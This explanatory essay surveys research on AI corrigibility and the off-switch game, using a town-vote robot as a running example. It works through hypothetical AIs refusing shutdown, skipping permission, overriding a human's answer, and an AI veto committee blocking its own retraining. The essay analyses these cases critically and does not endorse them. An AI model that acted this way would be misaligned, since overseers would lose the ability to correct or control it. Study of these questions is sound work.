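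The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his organisation MIRI think it defeats the whole approach of assistance games, in which an AI tries to satisfy a human's goals and has to infer them from her behaviour. Stuart Russell disagrees. He co-invented the off-switch game and founded CHAI, a centre at Berkeley that develops assistance games.

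The post describes an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each equally likely. It starts making blue paperclips, and people rush to switch it off. Blue paperclips must be wrong, but the AI has only an even chance of guessing which of the other two is right. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue what they want. By the AI's own standards, that is better as long as the result achieves at least half of what the AI is after. With a million remaining possible goals instead of two, even a very slight overlap between what people pursue and what the AI is after would be enough.

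MIRI points out that the AI would do better to refuse to shut down until it has found out which goal is right. Suppose it is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. It asks them their favourite colour, they say red, and it fills the universe with red paperclips.

The AI in this story was uncertain, but not about the thing it had wrong. The same problem could arise on a smaller scale in a town. Suppose the coffee robot's makers gave it a model in which residents care about taxes and class sizes, and left it to learn how much each matters. After years of study, it knows the weights precisely and concludes that the school should close. The residents object because the school hall is where the neighbourhood meets. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the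 evidence. The model assigns zero probability to the idea that residents value the hall, so no evidence can raise it, and the robot can only conclude that the residents are confused.

A model is misspecified if it cannot represent what humans actually value. With such a model, further study makes the robot surer of its answer but no closer to the right one.

Russell replies that an AI should never start out certain of something false. If it gives every possible goal some probability, it will keep moving towards the true one, and in the meantime it will act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe is also an action the AI can announce. If observing might do harm, perhaps because the AI is blocking a railway line, the AI should let people decide whether to allow it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell sees no problem. He adds that if the AI's final model gave people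 at least 99.9% of what a perfect one would, they would probably still be far better off than without help.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops learning when further evidence no longer seems worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule we can now write down would leave the AI far from people's true values at that point. An AI with a perfect rule would do the right thing, but people still couldn't stop it. If the rule contained a mistake, the AI wouldn't let anyone correct the mistake.

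According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Russell and Yudkowsky mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that it can't correct. Russell's argument works if this can't happen, and Yudkowsky's works if it can.

Nobody has settled this for superintelligent AI, but for something like the coffee robot, Yudkowsky's worry seems the more realistic. To infer values from behaviour, a robot has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and the post gives reasons why that is difficult: people want different things at different times, want things without wanting their consequences, and give different answers depending on how a question is worded. A designer has to decide which of these count as errors, and a robot that uses the wrong rule will misread every vote in the same way.

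### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and find that an AI can have a reason not to wait for the human's decision, even when the human is perfectly rational.

In the main example, an AI writes code to delete files on a woman's computer. She knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one, and the AI knows which version its code is for. The four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

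| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks the human before running the code. If she has the old version, saying yes would be worth −1 on average, so she says no. If she has the new version, saying yes would be worth +2 on average, so she says yes. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average.

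The AI does better if it runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. Running the old-version code is worth +1 on average. When it asks about the new-version code, she allows it if she has the new version, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall value is

(1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75.

If the AI could tell her which code it had written, always asking would be even better. She would allow the code only when the versions matched, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can tell the human everything it has seen loses nothing by always deferring.

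They also prove the reverse, that the AI loses nothing by never deferring if the human can tell it everything she has seen. This is a problem for deference based on ignorance, because a value learner keeps learning what people know. As it gets closer to knowing everything the residents know, it gains less by waiting for them.

Between these extremes, giving people more information can make an AI defer less. Garber and colleagues change the example to include three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two new types of code. If the woman sees only the first digit of her version number, the AI does best by asking about both types, which is worth 1. If she sees the whole number, it does best by asking about the first type and running the second without asking, which is worth 4/3. Her better-informed answers are right for the first type on all three versions, but the same answers would be wrong for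 the second type on two of them.

These games last one round, asking carries no penalty, and both players want the same thing. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise in practice. They also warn that the payoffs may leave out part of what people care about, so an AI that skips asking in order to raise those payoffs may still do harm.

The result about sharing information applies most directly to the town. If a robot has read the accounts and knows that the school needs a new roof, it can tell the residents and then abstain.

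### The assumptions behind the guarantee

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI that is uncertain about human preferences won't necessarily defer, even if the human is rational. He identifies three assumptions behind the original result: the AI maximises expected utility, it is certain that it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and it has perfect access to what the human wants.

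The first two conditions come from a theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent that meets both never expects to do worse by learning more before it decides, if the information is free. Waiting for the human is valuable partly because the agent learns by waiting.

Neth doubts that AIs will always maximise expected utility. Designers may want a system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when there is little evidence. Both kinds of agent sometimes refuse free information. The first kind, for example, may give more weight to the risk of being misled than to the benefit of learning the truth.

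He also doubts that an AI can be certain of following Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard, so real systems have to approximate it. They are also physical machines that can break, and a capable AI would know this. An agent that gives any nonzero probability to updating wrongly should turn down free information in some situation.

These two objections show that the guarantee can fail, but not that it would fail often. The third assumption is much easier to break. Neth uses Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, she approves 90% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

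Now suppose her answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob may have misheard her, or she may be lying or fooling herself. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 5 × ε = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob does better by booking without asking once ε, the share of Alice's answers that are misleading, is above about 1.2%. If he were less confident and thought the value was anywhere between −40 and 60, booking would be worth 10 and asking would be worth 18 − 26ε, so he would keep asking until ε reached about 31%.

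Rob still values Alice's opinion, because deferring to her is different from learning from her. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book no matter what she says. A voting robot could likewise poll every resident, study the answers and then vote as it had already planned.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to overrule Alice when her answer is probably a mistake, provided Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly. If Rob defers only when he starts with the right beliefs about those values, designers have to specify the beliefs correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard.

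He doesn't estimate how often AIs would fail to defer, but he notes that people send misleading signals all the time and that a single failure could be irreversible. To use Russell's example, an AI that was confident enough might carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turned the sky orange. People would most want the AI to ask before making this kind of decision.

### Making deference a goal

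If uncertainty doesn't keep an AI deferential, its designers can aim for deference directly. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) proposes an AI that acts on people's short-term preferences, including their preference that it shut down when they press the off button. Because the AI shuts down to satisfy that preference, and not because pressing the button gives it new information, its reason to shut down doesn't weaken as it learns.

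Christiano thinks an AI can easily predict that people don't want it to deceive them or resist correction, long before it understands the rest of their values. A more capable AI should predict this more reliably. He contrasts such an AI with one that defers only to advance long-term goals it is supposed to share with people. If its goals differ even slightly from theirs, it becomes their opponent. He expects assistance games to have this weakness, because the AI's model of people will inevitably be misspecified.

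He also argues that corrigibility tends to correct its own flaws. An AI that only roughly knows what people prefer still knows that they would like it to understand their preferences better, so it helps them improve its understanding. Designers then only have to make the AI corrigible enough for this process to start.

On this view, a robot that was right 99% of the time would still abstain if residents didn't want robots to decide whether their school stays open, and would vote if they wanted it to. It would need to predict only that one preference, and it could check by asking them.

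Christiano accepts that an AI that learns corrigibility from examples may fail in unfamiliar situations, and that corrigibility learned this way can't be an adequate safeguard against such failures. A reader also warns in a comment that a series of steps, each acceptable after the last, could lead to a terrible outcome. A town might let robots vote on bin collections, then the budget, then the school, and end up handing over most of its decisions without ever choosing to.

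*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI would aim to help a designated person, its principal, understand, correct and control it. It would accept shutdown or a change of goals unconditionally and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. Potham and Harms suggest that such an AI might become more corrigible as it grew more capable. The paper sets out a research plan, including tests on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, but reports no results.

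An AI whose only goal is to keep its principal in control has no values that would give it a reason to refuse an order. In one of Potham and Harms's training examples, an agent declines to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they mark this as a failure because the agent is pursuing something other than its principal's control. They therefore want certified principals, audits and technical limits that block some harmful actions even when the principal orders them. The AI's good behaviour then depends largely on the people in charge and on those limits.

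In an election, it is also unclear who a robot's principal is. If every robot voted as its owner wished, a company with 20 robots would control 20 votes. To avoid this, the robots would have to treat the whole town as their principal, but Potham and Harms leave the question of AIs with several principals to later research.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) instead ranks deference above an AI's other goals. The AI receives separate scores for waiting for the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The weights on these scores are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer.

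In the off-switch example, where the action's value is between −3 and 3, weights of 15, 9, 8, 7 and 1 can meet the conditions. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan and faces a human who errs 20% of the time would gain 0.37 on its task by overriding her. But its score for waiting would fall from +1 to −1, which subtracts 30 at a weight of 15, so it waits however much it learns. Nayebi proves that this works even if humans are imperfect, and whatever private information each side has. If the AI learns the scores imperfectly, the upper limit on its failure rate rises in proportion to the errors.

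Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a perfectly corrigible AI can leave people worse off. Suppose an action is worth +2 with probability 0.3 and −3 with probability 0.7, and the human approves everything without reading it. If the AI defers to her, the average result is −1.5. An AI that relied on its own judgement would switch itself off, for a result of 0. To guarantee that people don't lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that shutting down is safe and that the human is vigilant, meaning that she switches the AI off whenever what she knows suggests that would be better.

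Even when the human is fairly careful, keeping control gives people worse results. In the off-switch example, they get 1.58 instead of 1.95. In the town, they reach the right decision 84% of the time instead of 99%.

Continued deference may be worth its drawbacks, because residents can't easily tell a robot that is right 99% of the time from one that only thinks it is. The robot whose model leaves out the school hall is just as confident as one with a good model, so if robots stopped deferring whenever they were sure enough, both would stop. It is safer for residents to decide when a robot has earned a vote, based on a record they can check.

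### A veto for the most capable AIs

Dearnaley would give the most capable AIs more power than a vote. He suggests that a committee of the best-aligned ones, or some process of consensus, should be able to veto a decision that people would soon regret. He expects such AIs to be better than people at predicting the results of a decision and how people will feel about them. At first the AIs would only give warnings. People would grant them the veto after ignoring the warnings and regretting it often enough.

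This fits one part of his case for abstaining. If everyone should defer to the most accurate model of human values, the coffee robot should leave the decision to the committee.

The veto fits badly with his claim that an aligned AI has no use for a vote because it would only copy what people already want. A veto changes the outcome only when the committee and the majority disagree. If the committee's judgement is valuable in those cases, it would also have been valuable in the vote count. A veto is also much stronger than a vote, since it can overturn a decision of 101 to 0, while a single vote matters only near a tie.

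Accuracy alone rarely justifies a veto. If residents judge independently and are each right 55% of the time, even a committee that is right 99% of the time should get the weight of only about 23 ballots. A veto is easier to justify when residents share a mistake, such as believing the wrong number of pupils in the leaflet. But the committee could instead publish the right number and ask them to vote again.

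The veto reverses the roles in the off-switch game, so people propose plans and the AIs can block them, but the calculation is the same. If a plan that residents have approved is worth +2 with probability 0.7 and −3 with probability 0.3, a committee that checks it improves the expected result as long as it errs less than 39% of the time. If the probability of +2 is instead 0.99, a committee that errs more than 1.5% of the time makes the expected result worse.

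These sums leave out what happens after a mistake. People who wrongly switch off a robot can switch it back on, but if the committee wrongly blocks a decision, they can't reverse that without its consent. They may not even find out that it was wrong, because if a school never closes, nobody can see whether the town would have regretted closing it. When the committee could only give warnings, people sometimes ignored them and learned whether the warnings had been right, but they can't learn this way once the committee has a veto.

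An unlimited veto would also let the committee block a vote to retrain it, shut it down or abolish the veto. The committee might believe that people would regret any of these. If its model of their values were slightly wrong, it could then block the vote that would have corrected the model, which is the outcome Yudkowsky fears. To keep the committee corrigible, any veto would have to exclude decisions about the AIs themselves.

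A veto that only delays a decision would fit the case for abstaining much better. Suppose the town votes to close the school, and the committee predicts that residents will regret it. The committee could delay the closure for a year and publish its reasons. If 60 of the 101 residents still voted to close the school after reading them, it would close.
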